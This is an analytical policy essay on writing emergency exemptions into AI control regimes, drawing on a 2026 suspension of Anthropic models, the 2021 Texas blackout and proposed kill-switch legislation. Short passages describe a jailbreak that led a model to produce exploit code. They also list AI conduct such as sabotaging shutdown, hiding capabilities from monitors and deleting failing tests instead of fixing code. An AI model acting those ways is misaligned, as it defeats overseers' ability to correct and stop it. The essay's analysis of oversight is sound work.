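# Designing emergency exemptions in AI control regimes without creating loopholes

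## What AI controls restrict and why they need emergency exceptions

An emergency exemption is temporary permission to continue or act despite a control, because obeying the control would cause serious harm. An ambulance driver who passes a red light relies on one. AI control regimes are sets of rules and technical measures that limit, watch or stop AI systems. As hospitals, power companies and network defenders come to depend on these systems, a control that takes effect at the wrong moment can do more damage, so its designers have more reason to include an exemption. Exemptions are hard to design because people with no emergency will try to use them too.

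The three kinds of control are compute limits, monitoring and shutdown orders. A compute limit caps the computing power that developers may use to train or run AI, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule did this indirectly by capping semiconductor chip exports country by country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, until the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Monitoring means watching what people do with a system. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, requires customers of its Mythos models by default to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse, according to its product announcement *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A shutdown order is a binding instruction to stop or suspend an AI system or the data centre that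 runs it. The US Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 was formally a licence requirement but had this effect.

Each kind of control can itself create danger. A grid operator may need more computing power during a storm than its cap allows. A hospital's diagnostic tool may stop because the logging service that monitors it has failed. A shutdown order may remove a model while a security team is using it to fend off an attack.

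A designer who wants to prevent this can write a standing exemption or an emergency exemption. A standing exemption permanently excludes a category of users or uses from the control, such as military laboratories. An emergency exemption applies only in an emergency, such as when a rule lets a hospital run a suspended model for 48 hours after a train crash. Whoever decides on emergency exemptions can make two kinds of error. A false grant exempts someone who had no qualifying emergency, and a false refusal withholds or delays an exemption when the emergency was real. Delay counts as a false refusal because permission can arrive too late to save a patient.

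### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's directive is the best-documented case of a government abruptly withdrawing an AI model already in wide use. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier, on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's fullest account of the episode. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defensive work under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

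The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

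Both grounds were questionable. For years, Commerce had told cloud companies that remote access to software was not an export if the underlying code was not transferred. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear, while a Harvard Law Review essay found the fit with the export rules strained. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside.

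The directive did not restrict American users, but Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the export rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States as foreign, wherever they are. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out, and the model's provider may then not know who the user is. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by another law firm, Spencer Fane.

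The reach of a control or an exemption therefore depends on what the operator can verify before the deadline. If Lutnick's letter had exempted hospitals, Anthropic would have needed a way to identify hospital traffic that evening. A company that cannot sort its users by nationality in an hour and a half may not be able to sort them by profession either.

### Who lost access

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, all of whom lost access to it. The loss to cyber defenders is harder to determine. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published ten days before the directive, describes about 50 initial partners and about 150 new ones in more than 15 countries. The industries being added included power, water, healthcare and communications. These partners had used an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws.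 The smaller group that had moved on to Mythos 5 lost access to that model, but Anthropic's announcements do not name the group's members.

A government that issues a control without saying who is exempt leaves that decision to the vendor. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, citing a Bloomberg report, names Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos among the organisations that still had the older model, Mythos Preview. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its invitation to join Glasswing. Anthropic, a private company, was in effect deciding case by case which defenders kept a powerful tool, and it was not clear how it chose.

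### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Officials gave their reasons piecemeal. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to bypass its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that an administration official told Axios the government had already pressed Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also held that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

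BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He added that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

The case for speed is serious. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If a jailbreak had opened that ability to every Fable 5 user, attackers could have used it throughout a month-long consultation.

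Anthropic's answer was that no such thing had happened. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the letter gave no specifics, that officials had supplied only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak was narrow, amounting to a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. When the company later tested the exploit demonstration on other models, every one of them could reproduce it, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It argued that recalling a model on such grounds would, as a general standard, halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic did accept that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process. (Proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act would put a shutdown power into statute.)

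Anthropic had an obvious interest in this reading and ran the comparison itself. But it published details that others could check, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Kessler offered the committee no technical detail in reply. Based on the public record, the jailbreak looks minor. Some observers suspected a grudge. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models after a dispute over military contract terms.

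An authority already in conflict with the company imposed the control with immediate effect, on disputed evidence. For the design of exemptions, those facts matter more than who was right. A hospital caught in such a dispute cannot wait for the parties to settle it and should not have to depend on the goodwill of either.

### The return by named list

On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the entities named in its Annex A, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Annex A listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*,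 noted that it was unclear which companies the government had selected. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. It returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive. In return, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

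Annex A was closer to a standing exemption than an emergency one. An organisation qualified by being on the list, whether or not it faced a crisis, and one official could revoke the exemption at will. The list was practical because vendors could check it, and because it covered each institution's foreign employees, which removed the nationality problem that had forced the global shutdown.

The list also took two weeks to appear, and European officials and other American allies were left waiting without a date. It did not help hospitals or utilities that relied on Fable 5. The only formal way to get access was to apply for an export licence, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy review those applications. Mayer Brown's account of the directive mentions no faster track for emergencies.

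In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado takes the list as proof that narrower options existed from the start. This is mostly persuasive, because devising a list of vetted institutions did not require two weeks of negotiation, although by then Lutnick also had commitments from Anthropic that he lacked on 12 June. A regulator could draw up such a list before any model is in dispute.

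### Whether hospitals were affected

The claim that hospitals suffered is only asserted, and no first-hand account from a hospital has come to light. Maldonado cites British lawmakers as saying that hospitals were among Fable 5's users at the time of the shutdown, but names no hospital and describes no interrupted treatment. When the House of Lords debated the suspension on 16 June, one member warned that growing dependence on American companies in health, education and security was a critical vulnerability, but nobody in that exchange reported an affected hospital, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July, a House of Commons committee also warned about the future, saying that British scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim", as Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported.

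The clinical harm was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and few hospitals would have built anything critical on it, though Greenberg Traurig notes that some integrations adopt the newest model automatically. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout and gave most customers a fallback. The same directive could have done much more harm if it had restricted a model that hospitals had used for two years and for which they had no tested substitute. The case for emergency exemptions in medicine rests on that risk, not on any harm documented in June 2026.

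### The trade-off as expected cost

How generous should an exemption be? One way to reason about it is to add up the expected cost of both kinds of error:

expected cost = (probability of a false refusal × harm of a false refusal) + (probability of a false grant × harm of a false grant)

In an example with invented numbers, one request in five comes from a real emergency, refusing such a request does 50 units of harm, and granting any other request does 20. A regulator could refuse every request, grant every request, or check each one with a procedure that gets one case in ten wrong in either direction.

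| Rule | False refusals | False grants | Expected cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemptions | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Exempt on request | 0 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 16 |
| Exempt after a check | 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 1 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 | 2.6 |

Even a mediocre check beats both extremes by a wide margin, because each extreme accepts one kind of error every time it can occur. The table is also kind to exemption on request, since it holds the mix of requests fixed. Start with 100 requests, 20 of them real. Granting them all costs 1,600 units, against 1,000 for refusing them all. Once people learn that nobody checks, the 80 false requests might become 400, and the cost of granting everything rises to 8,000 while the cost of refusing everything stays where it was. (Break-glass access, in which users override a restriction themselves on condition that someone logs and reviews it, tries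 to keep the speed of exemption on request without this effect.)

The result depends on the numbers, and refusing everyone is the better rule in two situations. The first is when there is a good fallback. If a hospital can switch to an older model with little loss, so that a false refusal does 5 units of harm instead of 50, having no exemptions causes an average of 1 unit of harm per request, while the check causes 1.7. The second is when a false grant would be catastrophic. If its harm rises from 20 units to 1,000, as it might for a model that can break into power grids, the check causes an average of 81 units per request, compared with 10 for refusing everyone. The check would then be the better rule only if it let through no more than about one in ninety false requests. The designer could instead limit how long an exemption lasts or which capabilities it allows, so that a false grant can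 no longer do that much damage. Much of the work of designing an exemption is making the check more accurate and its mistakes less harmful.

Anthropic made this kind of choice with Fable 5's classifiers, which it set to block many requests it knew were probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this a safety margin. The classifier it added after the Amazon report flags even more harmless coding work. Each error does little harm, because a less capable model answers the blocked request, but the errors add up. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions diverted in this way by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic expected the update to help with everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results, among others.

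The numbers treat false grants as something that simply happens at a certain rate. In practice people bring them about, and an exemption becomes a loophole in four ways:

- An operator makes a false claim, reporting an emergency that does not exist.
- Users or officials stretch the definition of an emergency until it covers ordinary business.
- A temporary permission never ends, because officials keep renewing it or nobody has the job of switching it off.
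- An impostor poses as a hospital or another qualifying body, or uses credentials stolen from one.

No single safeguard covers all four. An identity check that stops every impostor will still let through a real hospital that invents an emergency, and a strict expiry date doesn't prevent an exemption from being granted on a false request.

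## Deciding which services qualify and what they need

A designer can shrink an exemption before drafting a word of it, by working out which services would really fail without AI. The work has four steps:

1. List every function that depends on an AI system. A function is a task, such as reading emergency scans, and one hospital may have dozens.
2. For each function, estimate the tolerable outage, which is how long the function can stop before someone comes to serious harm.
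3. Provide a fallback, a way to keep the function running without the restricted system, such as an older model or manual work.
4. Exempt only the functions that no fallback can carry.

The order matters because an operator who already has an exemption has little reason to pay for a fallback.

Whether a fallback is good enough depends on how quickly staff can start it and how long they can keep it going. A function needs an exemption if either of these holds:

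start-up time > tolerable outage

endurance of the fallback < length of the control

Suppose a water company uses AI to schedule its pumps. It can tolerate six hours without the system, and its engineers can take over by hand within two hours and keep going for five days. The company would need no exemption during a two-day suspension. In a nineteen-day suspension like Fable 5's, it would need one from the sixth day, which gives the regulator five days to check its claim. But nobody knew on 12 June how long that suspension would last, so a planner has to choose a length to prepare for. Three weeks seems a reasonable starting point.

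### How far services depend on AI

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. The consequences of failure differ greatly between uses. They note that when a bank's model fails, a customer may get an unneeded fraud alert, but a failed AI control system at a utility could leave homes without power or water. AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. As AI displaces workers, fewer people remain who could take over if it fails.

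This warning is about where whole industries are heading, so a regulator still needs a utility's own inventory to tell whether that utility would fail tonight.

Some hospitals have started their inventories. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that the American hospital group Parkview Health and other health systems now design the kill switch for an AI tool before they launch it. A team that plans how to switch a tool off also has to decide what staff will do afterwards, which is a large part of the inventory. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, similarly advises organisations in general to have a plan ready for an AI shutdown.

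A fallback should share as little as possible with the system it replaces. Parkview keeps a separate copy of its patient records in an independent cloud environment, which clinicians can open on a smartphone over the mobile network, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*. Shared components are easy to overlook. In the worldwide computer outage of July 2024, Seattle Children's hospital lost its virtual desktops and the directory service that handles staff log-ins for 12 hours. It cancelled all outpatient appointments and non-emergency operations on 19 July, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *September 2024 issue* (2024). AI played no part in that failure, but the hospital was sorting its work that day by how long an interruption each service could tolerate.

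Manual fallbacks tend to be slow. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, cites an outage in which radiologists had to transcribe their reports by hand and put off non-urgent cases. Fallbacks can also weaken as staff lose practice. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement as AI takes over more of the work. A radiologist who has not ranked a night's scans unaided for two years is a weaker fallback than the inventory indicates, so a hospital will have to measure endurance more than once.

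*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes that engineers define and test fallbacks for automated city systems before deployment. The fallback for power shortages rotates the cuts among customers but exempts clinics and lifts. Mushkani simulated a day of shortage with two groups, customers with medical or accessibility needs and everyone else. The fallback reduced the energy that the first group went without from 49.7 to 14.2 megawatt-hours. The other group's loss rose from 26.8 to 62.3, because the total shortage stayed the same. The data are synthetic and the original controller was set up to disadvantage the vulnerable group, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about real cities. But any exemption from a shared limit, including a limit on computing power, likewise leaves less for everyone else.

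### A hospital network sorts its AI uses

A hypothetical hospital network runs four AI uses on 1,200 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. A regulator is about to impose a control that may last three weeks. All figures are illustrative.

| AI use | Accelerators in normal use | Tolerable outage | Fallback | Accelerators to exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 300 | 30 days | Hold the claims and send them later | 0 |
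| Note-taking | 500 | 4 hours | Clinicians type their own notes | 0 |
| Imaging triage | 240 | 30 minutes | Radiologists check scans as they arrive (daytime only) | 120 |
| Sepsis alerts | 160 | 1 hour | Nurses score vital signs by hand (intensive care only) | 80 |
| Total | 1,200 | | | 200 |

Billing does not need an exemption, because the hospital can wait longer for its money than the control will last. For other services, how much staff like a tool is a poor guide to whether patients need it. Note-taking software, which listens to consultations and drafts the medical record, is the largest use and probably the one doctors would complain most about losing. But they can go back to typing within minutes and keep it up for three weeks if the network books fewer routine appointments.

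The two clinical uses qualify only in part. Imaging triage moves scans that appear to show a stroke or a bleed to the front of the queue. During the day, the network has enough radiologists to look at each emergency scan on arrival. At night, one radiologist covers several hospitals and an urgent scan could go unread for more than 30 minutes, so the network needs 120 accelerators for night-time emergency scans. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the alert system monitors patients' vital signs for early signs of it. Intensive-care nurses can score these signs by hand because each looks after only one or two patients, but nurses on general wards cannot, so the network needs 80 accelerators to monitor those wards.

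That leaves 200 accelerators, a sixth of the total, which the regulator can convert into a cap in FLOP. The network would need only 80 if it hired a second night radiologist. Before granting 200, the regulator should ask whether the network can't find another radiologist or would prefer not to pay one. A rural hospital may well have nobody available to hire.

The tolerable outage is the easiest entry to game, since a shorter one makes a stronger case for exemption. Comparing entries across services helps catch this. If nine similar networks can manage for four hours without note-taking software and a tenth reports ten minutes, the tenth should explain the difference.

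### Exempting functions instead of organisations

If the regulator had exempted the whole network, all 1,200 accelerators would have kept running, 1,000 of them on work that could wait or that staff could do by hand. The network could also have moved other work onto them, such as drug research for a commercial partner, without lying about being a hospital. An exemption for only night-time scans and general-ward sepsis alerts leaves much less room for other work, and an impostor who obtained it would gain much less. The narrower exemption reduces the harm of a false grant without making a false refusal more likely, provided that the inventory is right.

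Exemptions based on function are harder to check than exemptions based on name. A vendor that can check a customer against a list like the Commerce Department's of June 2026 may still be unable to tell whether that customer is processing a scan or an invoice. A regulator can largely solve this by naming both the organisation and the account or system that performs the exempt function. A hospital would then have to run its sepsis alerts and its billing under separate accounts, which is inconvenient to set up but only has to be done once. Texas now does something similar for gas facilities, after a flawed list caused problems there.

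### The Texas blackout of February 2021

In February 2021 an Arctic front froze power plants and gas wells across Texas. Early on 15 February, so many plants failed that operators at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had nine minutes to prevent the loss of another 17,000 megawatts of generation. Losing it could have blacked out the entire grid. They ordered load shedding, in which utilities cut off customers to bring demand down to supply. The cuts reached 20,000 megawatts by that evening and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and at least 210 people died during the cold spell, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator and the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

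The utilities' plans protected critical customers, such as hospitals and police stations. Most of the gas production and processing facilities the inquiry surveyed had no such protection, because nobody had identified them as critical. So when the utilities imposed blackouts to reduce demand, they cut power to some of the facilities that supplied gas to power plants. Those plants ran short of fuel, which worsened the power shortage the blackouts were supposed to relieve.

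ERCOT had not anticipated this. It orders load shedding, but the utilities decide which circuits to switch off. The state's application form for critical status also excluded "field services", which FERC and NERC think could have deterred gas producers from applying, however important their sites were.

The gaps in the list did not cause the blackout. Freezing accounted for 44% of the generating failures and gas supply problems for 27%. Loss of power explains only a fifth to a quarter of the fall in gas production, and that share includes power lines brought down by the weather as well as deliberate cuts. Sixty percent of the gas-fired units with fuel supply problems had failed or lost output before the first deliberate cut. FERC and NERC conclude that the deliberate cuts "partially contributed" to the decline in gas production, but that the exact extent is unknown.

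FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) explains that gas pipelines came through the cold almost unharmed because most of them had backup power. A backup generator works even if nobody has applied to exempt the facility from power cuts. A regulator should likewise put fallbacks ahead of exemptions, because every exemption list will have omissions and a facility with a fallback can survive being left off.

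Texas then set about making the inventory it had lacked. A law of June 2021, Senate Bill 3, created a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain. The deadline for the first map was 1 September 2022, about eighteen months after the blackout, according to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Mapping Report*. Two of the other changes would suit an AI exemption well:

- Gas companies now apply for critical status meter by meter. A company can protect a compressor station without protecting its head office.
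- Only facilities that have prepared to operate in a weather emergency can be designated as critical. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to exempt a hospital that has never tested a fallback.

FERC and NERC also recommended barring critical gas facilities from schemes that balance the grid by having customers reduce their demand. A site that can safely switch off on request has a weak claim to be indispensable. The same would apply to a hospital AI system whose operator sells its spare computing time as interruptible.

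Protecting more customers, such as the whole gas industry, would have left fewer households to share larger cuts. Utilities had to keep critical customers connected and also reserve circuits carrying at least a quarter of demand, so that automatic equipment could disconnect them if the grid began to collapse. That made it hard to rotate the blackouts among everybody else, and some people went without power for as long as four days. The right response to a gas plant missing from the protected list is to add that plant, along with whatever else the inventory shows to be essential.

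### Which large users Texas now cuts off

By 2025 Texas had a new kind of large customer to deal with. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires utilities to be able to curtail customers connected at transmission voltage, the high voltage that the largest users take, whenever the grid is shedding load. Utility Dive, a trade publication, describes the targets as data centres and other large, non-critical users. The bill spares two groups:

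- critical natural gas facilities, the kind that utilities had cut off in 2021
- critical load industrial customers, a term in Texas utility law for industrial sites where a loss of power would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition on the premises

The bill does not exempt data centres as a category. This part of the bill does not mention hospitals, but the utilities' load-shedding plans already protect them. The requirement applies only to customers connected after 31 December 2025, so older sites effectively have a standing exemption, whatever they do. Legislators often make such concessions to get a bill passed, but in an AI control regime this one would reward whoever built the most before the deadline.

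A second power in the bill relies on backup generators. New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts have to disclose theirs, so ERCOT knows in advance which large users have an alternative. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the services it can buy on the market, it can order sites whose generators cover at least half their demand to switch to those generators or reduce consumption. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026) reports that the state's utility commission voted in March 2026 to publish a draft rule with the detailed connection and disclosure requirements. The bill also sets up a voluntary scheme that pays large users to cut demand with at least 24 hours' notice.

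The Public Utility Commission of Texas has gone further with data centres that share a site with an existing power plant, which it covers in *Net Metering Arrangements Involving a Large Load Customer*. These data centres must be able to stop drawing power completely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation, according to the law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). The first dispute over this rule concerned a 260-megawatt AI data centre, planned in partnership with Google, beside a wind farm of about the same size. Another data centre of similar size at the same wind farm already had to cut its power use in emergencies, and the companies argued that requiring both to do so counted the wind farm twice.

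ERCOT replied that if a data centre's duty to curtail depended on the size of the generator next to it, companies could pair huge data centres with token generators and avoid curtailing most of their demand. In July 2026 the commission sided with ERCOT. It also rejected the argument that 30-minute shutdowns would damage servers and destroy data. It treated this as a commercial risk the companies had accepted in return for a faster connection. The companies did win a promise of 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", and they must apply for a review of the conditions within three to five years.

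AI companies will make the hardware argument again whenever a regulator proposes a shutdown power, and it will often be true. The commission seems right that a stop that is expensive for the operator is an emergency only if it seriously harms someone else. An exemption that counted the operator's own losses would cover almost every data centre.

These rules apply regardless of what a data centre computes. One that processes a hospital's night-time scans can receive the same order as one that generates advertising videos. A hospital in Texas therefore has to include in its inventory the building where its AI runs, and check whether that building has backup power and whether the vendor can move the work to another grid. If the vendor can move it, the hospital has a fallback and Texas has no reason to exempt the building.

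### Should AI itself count as critical infrastructure?

In 2026 Americans were also debating whether the federal government should designate AI as critical infrastructure, alongside sectors such as energy, water and healthcare. US law uses the term for systems so vital that losing them would debilitate security, the economy, or public health and safety.

The Texas blackout is a good argument for designation. Nobody had listed the gas facilities that supplied the power plants, and their failure spread to the plants. If many hospitals and utilities come to rely on the same few models, the companies that run those models will be in a similar position. The two-way dependence that Pendleton and colleagues describe makes this worse, because when the grid and an AI system need each other, a failure in either can bring down both. Designation could bring the companies into government planning and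 help them defend against attacks before such a failure happens.

However, AI is a technique with thousands of uses, and a designation broad enough to include sepsis alerts would also include chatbots that write product descriptions. Existing sectors already cover hospitals and utilities, including their AI tools. Another concern is that a company could use its new status to protect itself from regulation.

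How serious that worry is depends on how the exemption is worded, because designation alone need not exempt anyone from an AI control. Suppose a shutdown order exempts "operators of critical infrastructure". A hospital network would already qualify, and an AI company would qualify once it was designated. Because the exemption attaches to the organisation, it would cover everything the company runs, including the training of new models and the system the order was meant to stop, which would make the shutdown power nearly worthless.

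ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was tracking more than 438 gigawatts of requests from large users in June 2026, nearly 90% of it from data centres, Utility Dive reported. Companies will never build many of these projects, but the data centres' share is more than five times the record winter demand that ERCOT met just before the 2021 blackout. If Texas had put data centres on its list of critical customers, protected demand could eventually have exceeded the demand that ERCOT could cut.

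If the order exempts only "functions whose interruption would endanger life and for which no fallback exists", designation does not affect what is exempt. A company with 100,000 accelerators that serves the hospital network in the example could keep only 200 (0.2%) running, and only for the scans and sepsis alerts in the hospital's inventory. The hospital would request the exemption, since it knows which patients are at risk, and the company could not claim one of its own. A government could still designate companies for the security benefits, as long as it never made designation a ground for exemption.

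## Writing the exemption into the rule

An inventory tells the regulator which functions need protection. The next job is to write that protection into the rule, in words that a hospital's night manager, a vendor's lawyer and a judge will all understand in the same way. The drafter has five things to settle:

- the trigger, which is the condition that must hold before anyone may use the exemption
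- who decides whether it holds
- whether approval comes before or after use
- what happens if the decision is no
- what protects the services that depend on the system

The recent proposals for switching off AI systems focus on the power to do so and give little protection to the services that depend on them. Some older rules contain better examples to follow.

### Two proposed shutdown powers

In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. A few weeks earlier the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed a British counterpart, new clause 12 (NC12) of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). The campaign group ControlAI supports the American bill and worked with Sobel on the British clause, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch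 Amendment*.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has caused or contributed to a compromise of computer systems that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of State |
| Possible orders | Any proportionate action, including suspending some accounts, cutting off all users or shutting the system down | Shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system it runs |
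| Explanation | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Report to Parliament within seven days |
| Challenge | The company may petition within 48 hours, but the order stays in force | The High Court may vary or cancel enforcement measures and order compensation |
| Dependent services | Notice to users as far as practicable | No specific protection |

The American bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It defines four kinds of covered incident:

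- An AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second condition has a threshold of harm, which a court can check by counting deaths. The fourth could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. Since the Secretary can act when any one of the four conditions is met, the broadest condition sets the limit on that power.

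The sponsors' example shows how uncertain that limit is. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu presents the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one of two recent episodes whose problems the bill addresses. But the bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing, which is arguably what the Amazon researchers were doing when they jailbroke Fable 5. A model that obeys a cunning user is also not obviously pursuing a goal of its own. A government lawyer could reply that Fable 5 had acted against Anthropic's instructions in a high-stakes setting, which is one of the bill's examples of lost control. Because both readings are defensible, an official in a hurry would choose the more convenient one.

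### What the American bill offers a hospital

The most useful part of the bill for dependent services is its list of graduated measures. The department has to write rules on the technical abilities that companies must maintain, and in doing so it must consider requiring a range of responses to a credible risk. A company might slow the system down, disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it off. It might also move a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. That last measure is a fallback that the vendor has to prepare, which would help a hospital that cannot build its own. (An earlier version may share the fault that led to the order, so somebody would have to check.)

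However, the department only has to consider these measures. While writing the rules, it also has to consider "the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure". When the Secretary later issues an order, the bill requires only that the action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. An order could meet that test and still do more damage than the incident did, because nobody has to consider the damage the order would cause.

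California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, handled this point slightly better. It would have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. That was a weak duty too, but it would have applied on the day of the shutdown, when someone would know which hospitals were connected.

Suppose the hospital network from the previous section buys its sepsis alerts from a company that receives an order at six in the evening. The company must carry out the order and notify users as soon as practicable. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so the notification may arrive after the alerts have stopped. The network can tolerate one hour without them on its general wards.

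Only the company, not the network, can petition the Secretary. It has 48 hours to do so, and the petition counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. That could take seven days, or 168 times the tolerable outage. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but if it keeps the alerts running in the meantime, it risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Its lawyers will probably advise it to switch off everything the order might cover.

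The drafter can fix this by excluding the hospital's listed functions from the order at the outset and leaving the order in force during an appeal. Pausing the order would be a mistake, because it would give a model another week if it really is resisting shutdown, and every company would appeal to get a pause. The Secretary could already exclude the hospital's functions under the bill, but would need to know that they exist.

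The bill does have one standing exemption, for any entity that offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. This changes little at first, since such an entity would rarely earn $500 million from the technology. But the department must update its definitions every year and might lower that threshold. Whether anyone pays for a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is and doesn't show who needs it. The law would still exempt a free model that can break into power grids, but it would cover a charity hospital's sepsis alerts because a commercial vendor supplies them.

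### NC12 and the British bill

NC12 has a more demanding trigger on its face. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things: that something has compromised an important computer system, that AI caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. The clause defines a catastrophic risk as one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to any of the following:

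- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
- significant degradation of national security, defence or intelligence capabilities
- severe, large-scale harm to human life

Together, these qualifications lower the threshold for action. A minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a compromise that has a reasonable likelihood of contributing to disruption, which is well short of knowing that AI will cut off anyone's water. Some looseness is unavoidable, because a minister who waits for proof may wait until the water stops. But the definition sets a lower bar than the word "catastrophic" suggests.

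A more serious gap is that the test covers only the compromise, not the shutdown. Shutting down a data centre that runs hospital systems could itself cause large-scale disruption to essential services, which would meet the clause's definition of a catastrophic risk. The clause even covers some AI systems because providers of essential services use them. Sobel could have closed the gap by also requiring the minister to reasonably believe that the shutdown will do less harm than the compromise.

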